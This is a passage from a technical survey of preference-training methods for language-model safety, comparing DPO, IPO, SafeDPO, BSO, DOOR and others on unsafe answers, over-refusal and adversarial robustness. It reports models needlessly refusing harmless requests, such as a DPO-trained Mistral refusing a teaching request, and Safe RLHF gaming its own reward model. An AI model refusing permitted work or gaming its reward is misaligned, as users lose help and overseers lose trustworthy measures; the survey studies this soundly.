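The developers of Suan trained base models from eight families, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model went through SFT on general instructions and then one pass through a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 27,000 examples. They compared Suan with DPO, IPO and SafeDPO, which adds a penalty based on safety labels. Averaged over the eight models, their results are:

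| Training | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.05 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.69 |
| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 3.98 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.70 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.16 |

The second column averages results across four sets of harmful prompts. It counts unsafe answers rather than missing refusals, so nonsense counts as safe. This makes SafeDPO's low figure hard to interpret, because its answers had become much less helpful.

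Much as its fixed target would suggest, IPO kept over-refusal low, but the models still gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of the harmful prompts. *Suan* calls the safety gain marginal, which slightly understates a fall of more than a third in unsafe answers. The gain varied widely between models, with unsafe answers falling from 46% to 11% for Llama 3.1 but only from 44% to 34% for Gemma 2.

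The DPO model gave far fewer unsafe answers than the IPO model, but it also refused many more harmless requests. If every safe answer to a harmful prompt counts as a refusal, the separation measure from signal detection theory roughly measures whether the models also became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With XSTest as the harmless set, separation was 1.9 after SFT, 2.2 after DPO, 2.1 after IPO and 2.6 after Suan. With OR-Bench, DPO lowered it from 2.3 to 2.0, while Suan raised it to 2.9. Most of DPO's safety gain in this experiment therefore seems to come from refusing anything suspicious more readily.

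In one example, when asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for teaching, the DPO version of a Mistral model refused, repeated its refusal word for word, and then suggested educational websites. The Suan version gave a general list of steps, including testing on a virtual machine.

### Unequal tuning

Suan's developers chose its two constants in trial runs on Llama 3.1, and they chose τ using three of the nine benchmarks in the main comparison. They ran the other methods with the default settings from the original papers. This favours Suan, but tuning τ can't explain its whole advantage. With the worst of the five values of τ they tried, Llama 3.1 over-refused on 9.1% of XSTest prompts, less than half of DPO's 20.2%.

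The comparison with IPO is less conclusive. On Llama 3.1, IPO with default settings came close to tuned Suan. It gave 10.8% unsafe answers, against 8.9% for Suan, and over-refused less on XSTest (4.2% against 6.2%). A smaller τ would let IPO move further from the reference model, so tuning might close much of the gap on the other models too.

The learning rate may also have hurt DPO. *Suan* used a peak rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, 200 times Rafailov and colleagues' published default. It trained only small matrices added to each model, a technique that usually calls for higher rates. But DPO keeps widening the margin on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, so a high rate could damage the model more than it would under a method whose updates shrink quickly. The repeated refusal in the Mistral example would fit this explanation. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, where every method was tuned,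 DPO was more helpful than IPO, the reverse of the order in *Suan*. That comparison used general helpfulness data, so the difference in tuning is only one possible reason.

The preference term adds up log probabilities without dividing by length, so a short refusal usually counts as more probable than a long harmful answer, even if the model seldom refuses. Suan then trains little on the pairs that could teach it to refuse. This may be one reason it gave nearly twice as many unsafe answers as DPO, though the results don't isolate the effect.

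### How beta affects safety

A low beta lets the model move further from the reference model, but the effect on safety depends on the preference pairs. A low beta should make the model refuse more if the pairs rank refusals above harmful answers, but it could speed up the loss of refusals if they come from general helpfulness data. A high beta keeps the model close to the reference model's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is safe.

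*Suan* reports a test of several beta values on Llama 3.1 for DPO, SafeDPO and Suan, but not for IPO. At the lowest value, 0.01, DPO's answers were so poor that its rate of unsafe answers no longer measured safety. Raising beta didn't reliably keep DPO or SafeDPO closer to the reference model. At every value tested, both over-refused more than Suan and were less helpful, which is some evidence that the default beta didn't cause DPO's poor results.

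The collapse at a beta of 0.01 contrasts with Mahadik and colleagues' results, in which the same value gave Qwen3 models their best overall chat scores. The learning rate is a likely reason for the difference, since a low beta allows large changes to the model and a high learning rate makes them quickly. A beta that is safe in one project may not be safe in another with a different learning rate or different data.

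Beta works more predictably in Suan, where it multiplies a separate penalty. As beta rose, the model's results moved steadily towards those of the SFT model, which gave unsafe answers to 46% of the harmful prompts. A large beta therefore loses part of the safety gain but leads to fewer needless refusals. If the SFT model already refused well, a large beta would help preserve its refusals.

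## Adding a safety penalty to the reward

IPO, SimPO and AlphaPO change the shape of the loss, but they still train the model towards whichever answer the dataset marks as preferred, even if that answer is a working phishing email. Other methods also use safety labels and penalise harmful answers no matter how helpful they are.

### Helpfulness under a limit on harm

The goal of these methods is a model that is as helpful as possible while giving no harmful answers. Let r be an answer's reward for helpfulness and c its cost, which is above zero if the answer is harmful. The model should then maximise

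average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every answer y that π can give

*Safe RLHF* starts from this goal but relaxes it to suit reinforcement learning, requiring only that the average cost stay within a limit. A model can meet that limit and still give harmful answers. For example, if nine answers in ten are refusals with a cost of −1 and the tenth is a harmful answer with a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which meets a limit of zero. A stricter limit makes harmful answers rarer but doesn't rule them out.

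Safe RLHF trains a reward model on the helpfulness ranking and a cost model on the harmlessness ranking and the safety labels. PPO then trains the language model to maximise the reward minus λ times the cost. The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how heavily harm is penalised. It rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once the average cost is within it.

Three rounds of this training on Alpaca 7B cut the share of answers that crowdworkers marked as harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness, which means it would win about 89% of direct comparisons. The adjustable weight on the safety penalty seems to matter, because none of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 worked as well. Harmlessness improved much less when a plain safety classifier replaced the cost model.

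*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors. One requires the model to meet the limit with high probability, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method weighs reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters.

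Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, keep the limit on the average but replace reinforcement learning with two stages of DPO. Their method, SACPO, relies on a property of the formula for the best model. If g is a score for safety, the best model for the combined reward r + λg is proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) × exp(λ × g(x, y)/β)

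The first two factors describe the best model for helpfulness alone. A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first, then use the result as the reference model for a safety stage with beta divided by λ. If beta is 0.1 and λ is 10, the safety stage uses a beta of 0.01.

The order of the stages doesn't matter in theory, and the two orders usually gave similar results, but they differed when beta was 0.01 in the second stage. Wachi and colleagues had no efficient way to find the right λ during training, so they tried several values. They also tested a variant, P-SACPO, which trains one deliberately strict model and averages its parameters with those of the helpful model. With GPT-4 as the judge and the SFT model as the baseline, SACPO did better than Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

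### From minus infinity to three rules

Kim and colleagues return to the strict goal of no harmful answers. Their method, SafeDPO, gives every harmful answer a reward of minus infinity and leaves the rewards of safe answers unchanged. The formula for the best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), so harmful answers get a probability of zero.

In the earlier example with three possible answers, the best model gave a refusal a probability of 78.4%, a vague answer 17.3% and a harmful answer 4.2%. If the harmful answer's reward is minus infinity, the probabilities become 81.9%, 18.1% and 0%. The refusal is still about 4.5 times as probable as the vague answer, so the penalty doesn't affect the choice between safe answers. The solution exists as long as the reference model gives safe answers some probability, which it usually does because a refusal is usually available.

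A training loss can't contain an infinite reward, but the Bradley-Terry formula shows what one implies for each pair. A safe answer beats a harmful one with certainty, even if everyone found the harmful one more helpful. For two safe answers, the helpfulness ranking stands. For two harmful answers, the formula subtracts infinity from infinity and gives no result, and the best model would never produce either answer anyway. This leads to three rules for editing a dataset ranked by helpfulness:

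| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or harmful | Keep the pair |
| Harmful | Safe | Swap the labels, so that the safe answer is preferred |
| Harmful | Harmful | Drop the pair |

SafeDPO then trains on the edited pairs much as DPO does. It needs no reward model, no cost model and no ranking by harmlessness.

Kim and colleagues also add an offset to mixed pairs, which they call a safety margin:

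SafeDPO loss for a mixed pair = −log σ(margin − Δ)

The gradient weight is then σ(Δ − margin). In the phishing example, the reward margin is 2.0, and DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.119. Setting Δ to 10 raises the weight to 0.9997. The weight stays above one half until the reward margin reaches 10. At a beta of 0.1, that requires the gap between the two log probabilities to widen by 100, compared with 20 in the example.

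Amini and colleagues' offset has the same form but depends on the difference between two scores, whereas SafeDPO's is the same for every mixed pair and zero for all others. A very large offset effectively removes the weight from the update, and Rafailov and colleagues had linked the absence of that weight to degenerate text. Kim and colleagues found that an offset of 50 made the model less helpful and recommend values up to 10.

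### Safer answers, more needless refusals

With the offset at 10, Kim and colleagues compared SafeDPO with the earlier methods on a 7B model. The first three columns of results show the share of answers that were harmless:

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF, cost model | PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 | Unsafe XSTest prompts | Over-refusal, safe XSTest prompts | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 96.6% | 84.5% | 3.2% | 4.2 |
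| SACPO | 89.6% | 96.1% | 86.0% | 2.4% | 2.8 |
| P-SACPO | 85.5% | 94.1% | 84.5% | 1.2% | 3.9 |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 100% | 100% | 12.4% | 4.6 |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model and is scaled so that the SFT model scores 0 and DPO on the helpfulness ranking scores 10. SafeDPO's harmless ratio stayed between 95.5% and 97.9% on models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. SafeDPO took 23 minutes to train, compared with almost ten hours for Safe RLHF, including its reward and cost models.

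The model trained with SafeDPO needlessly refused 31 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts, and the one trained with Safe RLHF refused eight. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the strict limit on harm, but the limit alone can't explain it, because a helpful answer to a safe prompt is not harmful and the best model under the strict goal would still give it. The SafeDPO model must have generalised too broadly, perhaps because it learned from a safety dataset with few harmless prompts that look dangerous. The offset may add to the problem, but the XSTest comparison doesn't include smaller offsets.

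The separation measure from signal detection theory suggests that SafeDPO did more than make the model more likely to refuse. SafeDPO's separation would be infinite if its harmless ratio were exactly 100%, but 3.5 if the true ratio were 99%, compared with 2.9 for Safe RLHF, 3.1 for SACPO and 3.3 for P-SACPO. This rough measure again counts every harmless answer to an unsafe prompt as a refusal. It suggests that SafeDPO separates harmful from harmless requests at least as well as the other methods, but with a lower threshold for refusing.

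Human evaluators judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, compared with 93.2% for Safe RLHF and 43% for the SFT model. The three models' helpfulness ratings were 0.499, 0.497 and 0.868 respectively. The large drop from the SFT model may partly reflect how helpfulness was measured, because the questions came from the safety dataset and these evaluators ignored safety when judging helpfulness. A model that stopped helping with harmful requests would score lower even if it handled every ordinary request as well as before.

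*Suan* provides some evidence of a wider loss of helpfulness. In its experiments, SafeDPO was also much less helpful on ordinary chat benchmarks, and the preferred answers became much less probable as a Gemma 2 model was trained.

Comparisons of helpfulness also depend heavily on the scoring model. When Kim and colleagues used a reward model very similar to the one Safe RLHF had trained against, Safe RLHF scored 10 and SafeDPO 1.3. With the reward model used in the table, SafeDPO was slightly ahead. Safe RLHF had apparently learned to raise its score from its own reward model in ways that didn't raise its scores from other judges. When GPT-5.1 compared only pairs in which both answers were safe, it rated SafeDPO's answer more helpful 60% of the time against Safe RLHF and 74% against SACPO.

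### How much the swapped pairs contribute

Kim and colleagues tested the offset separately by adding it to ordinary DPO on three versions of the data. The table gives the cost model's harmless ratio, with small differences from the main comparison:

| Preference pairs | No offset | Offset of 2 | Offset of 5 | Offset of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by helpfulness | 38.6% | 43.8% | 49.5% | 51.6% |
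| Ranked by helpfulness, unsafe preferred answers removed | 50.5% | 56.0% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| Ranked by harmlessness | 76.8% | 86.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| SafeDPO's edited pairs | – | – | – | 97.2% |

Even without an offset, SafeDPO was about as harmless as Safe RLHF. Its data then differ from the filtered helpfulness data only by including the pairs that the filter removed, with their labels reversed. These pairs therefore account for most of the rise in harmlessness from about 50% to nearly 90%, and the offset adds several more points.

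The offset works poorly on the original helpfulness ranking because it gives almost no weight to the pairs that SafeDPO swaps. When the preferred answer is harmful and the other is safe, the offset changes sign, and the pair's starting weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.00005. The model is no longer trained to prefer the harmful answer, but it doesn't learn to choose safety over helpfulness either. This is nearly the same as deleting the pair, which may be why the original ranking with an offset of 10 gave almost the same result as the filtered ranking with no offset.

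The offset helps far more with the harmlessness ranking, which already puts the safe answer first in every mixed pair. With this ranking, the offset raised the harmless ratio by 17 points, to within a few points of SafeDPO's. But SafeDPO scored higher on helpfulness, 4.9 against 3.4, probably because it still ranks safe answers by helpfulness. The harmlessness ranking also keeps the pairs of two harmful answers that SafeDPO drops.

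### A finite price for harm

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, replace the infinite penalty with a finite one. Their method, Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO), subtracts a constant C from the reward of every harmful answer:

safety-adjusted reward = r(x, y) − C × s(y), where s is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one

The best model for this reward can still give harmful answers. For one harmful and one safe answer to the same prompt, its odds are

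odds of harmful against safe = reference odds × (helpfulness odds)^(1/β) × e^(−C/β)

The helpfulness odds are the number of people who find the harmful answer more helpful divided by the number who find the safe one more helpful. With a penalty of 1 and a beta of 0.1, the last factor is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045.

Whether this is enough depends on how many people find the harmful answer more helpful than the safe one. If 70% do, the helpfulness odds are 7 to 3, and raising them to the tenth power multiplies the reference odds by about 4,800. The penalty reduces that multiplier to 0.22, so the harmful answer becomes less likely relative to the safe one than it was before training. If 90% do, the multiplier is about 158,000 even with the penalty. To prevent the harmful answer from becoming relatively more likely, the penalty has to exceed the natural logarithm of the helpfulness odds, which is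 0.85 in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

The penalty also leads to SafeDPO's offset. People rank the answers by r alone, while the model's implicit rewards should represent r minus the penalty. To predict the rankings, the loss has to add the penalty back:

loss = −log σ(margin + C × [s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)])

When the preferred answer is safe and the other is harmful, the bracket is −1, and the loss is the same as SafeDPO's with C in place of Δ. Kim and colleagues introduced the offset to strengthen training on mixed pairs, while Nguyen and colleagues derive it from the reward.

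### Does the offset change the best model?

Kim and colleagues prove that their offset leaves the best model unchanged, while a larger penalty in BSO makes harmful answers less likely. Both results are correct because the two methods apply the same formula to different labels.

Suppose ten people compare a harmful answer with a safe one, and seven find the harmful one more helpful. Each vote pushes the model towards the answer it favours, with a strength equal to the gradient weight. The table shows the average push at the start of training, and the safe answer's reward margin over the harmful one at which the pushes balance:

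| Labels | Penalty | Push towards the harmful answer | Push towards the safe answer | Best margin for the safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original votes | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.85 |
| Original votes | 1 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| After swapping | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Infinite |
| After swapping | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | Infinite |

The penalty never changes which way an individual vote pushes the margin. The original votes push in opposing directions, and the penalty changes the balance between them, so the best margin changes too. After swapping, all ten labels favour the safe answer, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The best margin is then infinite, and subtracting a finite offset leaves it infinite.

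Training always stops at a finite margin, so SafeDPO's offset can still change the resulting model. The proof also assumes every safety label is correct. If the safety labels were swapped in 5% of otherwise identical mixed pairs, the best margin would be about 2.9 without an offset and 12.9 with an offset of 10.

### Swapping labels and adding a penalty

Nguyen and colleagues train a version of BSO that first swaps and drops pairs exactly as SafeDPO does, then adds the penalty to the loss. They argue that swapping reproduces the effect of a very large C without the numerical instability that putting such a C directly into the loss would cause. A moderate C in the loss then adds further pressure on mixed pairs.

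This counts safety twice during training, because the swapped labels already put safety first and the penalty makes the model train harder on them. The penalty doesn't change the best model, since the swapped labels already imply an infinite penalty when they are correct. But the formula with e^(−C/β) describes a model trained on people's actual helpfulness rankings. Once the labels have been edited, C is no longer a penalty that a sufficiently helpful answer could outweigh. Instead, it controls how hard the model trains on mixed pairs, much like SafeDPO's offset.

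BSO also offers a choice of loss curves. DPO's gradient weight can never exceed 1, but the curve that Nguyen and colleagues prefer has no upper limit:

weight = (R^(1 + λ) + R^(−λ)) / 4, where R = e^(C − margin) for a mixed pair

Here λ controls how steeply the weight rises and is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier. At R = 1 the weight is 0.5, as in DPO. With λ at 0.2 and a penalty of 10, the phishing pair would have a weight of about 3,700, compared with 0.9997 under SafeDPO.

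The main experiments use a penalty of 30. Taken literally, the formula then gives each mixed pair a starting weight of around 10¹⁵. The training code clips large gradients, which keeps the updates finite, but even one mixed pair would dominate the update for its batch, leaving pairs of safe answers ranked by helpfulness with almost no influence.

### How well BSO works

Nguyen and colleagues trained two small chat models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, on the version of PKU-SafeRLHF that Kim and colleagues had used. On both models, BSO scored higher than SFT, Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its lead was smaller on the Llama model, where a DeepSeek-V4 judge also ranked it first on both measures.

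Among eight penalties from 5 to 50, a penalty of 30 gave the Qwen model its best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, with a harmless ratio slightly above SafeDPO's. Lower penalties left too many harmful answers, while at 40 and above the model became less helpful without becoming safer. The best value of λ, which sets the steepness of the curve, was 0.2. Both helpfulness and harmlessness dropped sharply with the steeper curves at 0.6 and above.

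Two problems weaken these results as evidence. The tests of C and λ used the same kind of evaluation as the main comparison, which favours BSO if the other methods had less tuning. The comparison also doesn't measure over-refusal, the main weakness of SafeDPO, and BSO puts even more weight on mixed pairs than SafeDPO does. The helpfulness scores come from prompts in the safety dataset, so they might not show whether a model had started refusing harmless requests elsewhere.

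### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

SafeDPO and BSO label each answer only as safe or unsafe, which leaves out the three severity levels that Ji and colleagues recorded in PKU-SafeRLHF. Minor harm is brief, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law and may seriously hurt individuals, while severe harm is widespread and lasting. With a yes-or-no label, an insult receives the same penalty as instructions for a serious crime. SafeDPO also drops a pair of harmful answers even when one is far worse than the other. The classifier experiment in *Safe RLHF* suggests that this information is useful, since a cost model that also learned from rankings worked better.

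Labels can also turn a small difference in judgement into a large difference in training. Consider a general answer about how burglars choose houses, which could help a homeowner or a burglar. If an annotator marks it as safe, SafeDPO ranks it above an unhelpful refusal. If another annotator thinks it gives slightly too much detail and marks it as harmful, SafeDPO ranks the refusal higher and trains on the pair with the full offset.

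Yuan and colleagues' safety score for safe completions changes more gradually. A slight violation might lower the score of the answer about burglars only to 0.9, which would leave it 90% of its reward. A more serious violation lowers the score further, to zero in the worst cases. The criterion in the policy behind these scores is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to causing harm, which is a matter of degree.

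With yes-or-no safety labels, a bare refusal and the more constructive kind that *ALTSTEER* aims for both count as safe. But SafeDPO keeps the helpfulness ranking between them, so it can still learn to prefer the constructive one.

Like the labels, the harmless ratio doesn't show how bad the harmful answers are. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, Yuan and colleagues rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training. In the controlled experiment, which changed only the safety training, human reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer answers after safe-completion training.

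A finite penalty could take severity into account. Nguyen and colleagues suggest richer safety labels as future work. With beta at 0.1, penalties of 1, 2 and 3 for three severity levels would multiply the odds of a harmful answer by e⁻¹⁰, e⁻²⁰ and e⁻³⁰. For the penalties to distinguish between levels, a developer would have to train on the original helpfulness rankings, because swapping them treats every level as infinitely bad. Ranking two harmful answers by severity would also bring back pairs that train the model to comply less harmfully instead of refusing.

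Severity is also harder to label reliably than harmfulness. Ji and colleagues' classifier had an F1 score of 0.93 for whether an answer was harmful, but 0.67 for severe harm, 0.81 for moderate harm and 0.49 for minor harm.

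## Whether the learned refusal holds up in unfamiliar cases

A model can refuse most harmful prompts that resemble its training data and still answer harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. A request can be unfamiliar because its topic was rare in the preference pairs, it is in another language, or its wording is adversarial. Researchers test adversarial wording with methods such as prefilling, suffix and multi-turn tests. DPO often makes models safer on all of these tests, but usually less so than on familiar prompts, and researchers disagree about whether the loss or the data causes this gap.

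### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They started from versions without the original safety training, so the models had to learn refusal from the preference pairs alone. Every pair ranked a safe answer above a harmful one. After ordinary DPO, the models gave the safe answer the higher probability in 84% to 89% of held-out pairs from the same dataset. On three outside benchmarks, they still gave harmful answers to 23.5% of prompts, down from about 85% before training. On five adversarial tests, the figure was 37.4%.

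Ranking two given answers is easier than writing a safe one, so the first result isn't directly comparable with the others. A breakdown by topic is more informative. On topics that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, the models answered 29.7% of the benchmark prompts harmfully, compared with 16.5% on better-represented topics. Some of the rare topics may simply be harder, but the gap is consistent with refusal transferring only partly to new topics.

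### The case against the DPO loss

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that the loss itself is poorly suited to teaching refusal. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The gradient weight shrinks as the reward margin grows, so a refusal stops gaining probability soon after it pulls ahead of the harmful answer.
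2. The loss has no term for answers outside the pair, so training may make some of them more probable at the refusal's expense.
3. People can phrase harmful requests in practically unlimited ways, and a safety dataset covers only a few of them.
4. Refusal learned through DPO therefore generalises poorly.

The first premise follows from the gradient, but how soon the refusal stops gaining probability depends on beta. With beta at 0.1, the gap between the two answers' log probabilities has to widen by 20 before the weight on the gradient falls to 0.119. Zhao and colleagues set beta to 0.5, so the gap only has to widen by 4. A 300-token harmful answer can lose that much log probability with hardly any change to each token's probability, so the weight can become small even if the refusal has gained nothing. But the weight scales the gradient for both answers equally, so it can't by itself explain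 why the harmful answer's log probability usually changes more.

Rafailov and colleagues had found that training without this weight produced degenerate text. The two findings are compatible, because the danger comes from pushing the harmful answer's log probability down without limit. A refusal's log probability can't rise above zero, and its gradient shrinks as the refusal approaches certainty. A loss could therefore drop the weight for the refusal and keep it for the harmful answer.

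The second premise describes likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues demonstrated in 2024. The size of this effect depends heavily on the preference pairs. The effect also concerns unfamiliar answers to a familiar prompt, whereas the conclusion is about unfamiliar prompts. The argument must therefore also assume that making refusals more probable on training prompts makes them more probable on new ones, and only experiments can settle whether it does.

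### DOOR and W-DOOR

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR), trains the two answers with separate terms:

DOOR loss = −log π(y⁺ | x, b) − (2/β) × log σ(−β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the refusal. The prefix b is the opening of a harmful answer, cut off at a random point, which trains the model to switch to a refusal after it has started answering harmfully. The second term, negative preference optimisation, makes the harmful answer less probable. Its gradient weight is 2σ(implicit reward of y⁻), which shrinks as that answer becomes less probable.

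In the phishing example, when the email's implicit reward falls to −1.8, the weight on suppressing the email drops from 1 to 0.28, while the weight on the refusal stays at 1. Under DPO, the weight on both answers drops from 0.5 to 0.12. To protect general ability, Zhao and colleagues combine the DOOR loss with SFT on ordinary instructions, giving SFT 80% of the total weight.

Their second method, W-DOOR, also weights each token of the refusal:

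token weight = [π*(token) / π₀(token)]^(1/τ)

Both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. Ideally, π* would be a perfectly safe model. In practice, Zhao and colleagues use one trained with preference data, such as a DPO model. When τ is 5, a token gets a weight of 2 if this model gives it 32 times the probability that the reference model does, and a weight of 1 if the two probabilities are equal. Words that turn an answer towards refusal, such as "cannot", tend to get high weights, although the estimates are noisy. W-DOOR therefore depends on DPO to identify the important tokens, even though its developers doubt how well DPO teaches refusal.

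The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on three kinds of adversarial test, accuracy on HellaSwag (a test of common-sense sentence completion), and the refusal rate on XSTest. "SFT" means training on refusals with the same practice after bad openings:

| Model and training | Prefilling | Suffix | Multi-turn | HellaSwag | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 54.7 | 30.7 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 40.9 |
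| SFT | 7.1 | 14.3 | 51.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 48.9 | 56.5 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 34.6 | 19.0 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 42.2 |
| SFT | 1.0 | 15.6 | 50.5 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| DPO | 6.0 | 14.8 | 44.6 | 47.8 | 43.8 |
| DOOR | 0.9 | 10.6 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 0.5 | 10.3 | 34.7 | 50.7 | 44.0 |

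W-DOOR matched or beat DPO on every safety measure here and kept more general ability, but the results only partly support the argument against DPO. DPO did clearly worse than SFT on the prefilling tests, which closely resemble training the model to refuse after a harmful opening. It did slightly better than SFT on the suffix tests, and the Gemma DPO model did better than both SFT and DOOR on the multi-turn tests. Zhao and colleagues also found that training on refusals after harmful openings made DPO more robust, so part of the benefit comes from the data.

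The more direct evidence for their argument is that the DPO model gave refusals a lower average probability after a harmful opening than the original model did. The training settings may have contributed to this result. All models were trained for ten epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, ten times Rafailov and colleagues' default, and DPO lost more general ability than the SFT-based methods as training continued.

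The XSTest figures are hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues present them as refusals of harmless questions, but the 40.9% rate before training is far above the 10.8% that Guan and colleagues measured for the similar Llama 3.1 8B. If the figures cover the whole suite, in which 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe, a model that refused only the unsafe prompts would score 44.4%. W-DOOR's 44.0% could then reflect good judgement, or a mixture of answering unsafe prompts and refusing safe ones.

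Another group found a smaller advantage for W-DOOR. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, compared it with safety-trained DPO on Llama 3 8B. W-DOOR gave fewer harmful answers on three of seven benchmarks, including HarmBench (2.8% against 5.7%), but more on the other four, including SORRY-Bench (30.5% against 14.8%).

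### Conflicting evidence on a separate refusal term

If DPO generalises poorly because it lacks a separate SFT term, methods that have one should generalise better. One such method is odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and uses no reference model.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, found the reverse. They trained a 7B Llama model on a mixture of general instructions and PKU-SafeRLHF, then tested it on held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and on two unseen sets of harmful prompts. The table shows how often it gave unsafe answers when it should have refused:

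| Training | Held-out prompts | First unseen set | Second unseen set |
|---|---|---|---|
| General SFT only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

DPO transferred well, while ORPO did much worse on both unseen sets. Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO's SFT term may be the cause. The DPO model refused no more than 2.2% of harmless prompts, but those prompts came from ordinary instruction datasets and weren't chosen to resemble harmful requests. The SFT model had seen no safety data, so the table doesn't compare DPO with SFT on refusals.

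*Objective Matters* (2026), by contrast, found that longer training made DPO models more vulnerable to adversarial prompts, much as it did with SFT, in experiments where models also had to learn a task. ORPO models stopped becoming more vulnerable and in several settings became more robust. The paper suggests that because DPO has no SFT term, it lets a model's answers shift further. The effect of such a term probably depends on what the supervised examples teach. SFT on a general task can encourage compliance, whereas DOOR applies SFT to refusals.

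### Rebalancing the two answers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a different diagnosis in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*. They suspect that a model overfits whichever answer in a pair it already understands better. To estimate understanding, they measure how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token, averaged over an answer. They write this estimate of mutual information as I⁺ for the preferred answer and I⁻ for the dispreferred one.

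In one experiment, 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF were split into two halves, one with small differences between I⁺ and I⁻ and one with large differences. DPO on the large-difference half produced wider reward margins but less safe models. For a 7B Mistral model, the share of safe answers was 1.3 percentage points lower on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 4 points lower on the unsafe half of XSTest.

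Their method, balanced DPO (B-DPO), multiplies the push on the preferred answer by λ⁺ and the push on the dispreferred answer by λ⁻:

λ⁺ = 2(I⁻)^α / [(I⁺)^α + (I⁻)^α]

λ⁻ = 2(I⁺)^α / [(I⁺)^α + (I⁻)^α]

If I⁺ is twice I⁻ and α is 1.5, the push on the preferred answer is multiplied by 0.52 and the push on the dispreferred answer by 1.48. A further factor restores DPO's usual gradient weight, so the overall update still shrinks as the ordinary reward margin grows.

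For harmful prompts, the models usually had higher mutual information with the safe answer. B-DPO therefore tends to weaken the push towards refusal and strengthen the push away from the harmful answer, while DOOR keeps the push towards refusal constant. Both methods improved on DPO in their developers' tests, so a weakening push towards refusal can't be the only obstacle to robustness. *Suan* also supports this, because its loss stops training sooner than DPO's on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

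These are the percentages of safe answers in B-DPO's main comparison:

| Model and training | StrongREJECT | Suffix test | Automated rewriting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, original | 80.5 | 97.4 | 58 |
| DPO | 84.0 | 93.5 | 76 |
| B-DPO | 92.0 | 98.6 | 80 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 47.1 | 77.0 | 32 |
| DPO | 70.3 | 65.3 | 72 |
| B-DPO | 73.5 | 81.8 | 80 |
| Vicuna 7B, original | 67.5 | 75.4 | 44 |
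| DPO | 78.9 | 90.5 | 56 |
| B-DPO | 85.6 | 90.9 | 58 |

DPO made two of the models safer on StrongREJECT but less safe on the suffix test. A developer who tested only plain harmful requests would have missed that drop. B-DPO avoided it, and its scores on four general benchmarks stayed within two points of DPO's. But its advantage over DPO is uncertain. The rewriting test used only 50 prompts, so a single prompt changes the score by two points. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also chose α using StrongREJECT results on Qwen2, where B-DPO's gain on that benchmark was largest. They used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so the comparison doesn't measure over-refusal.

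### Wider margins and the order of the pairs

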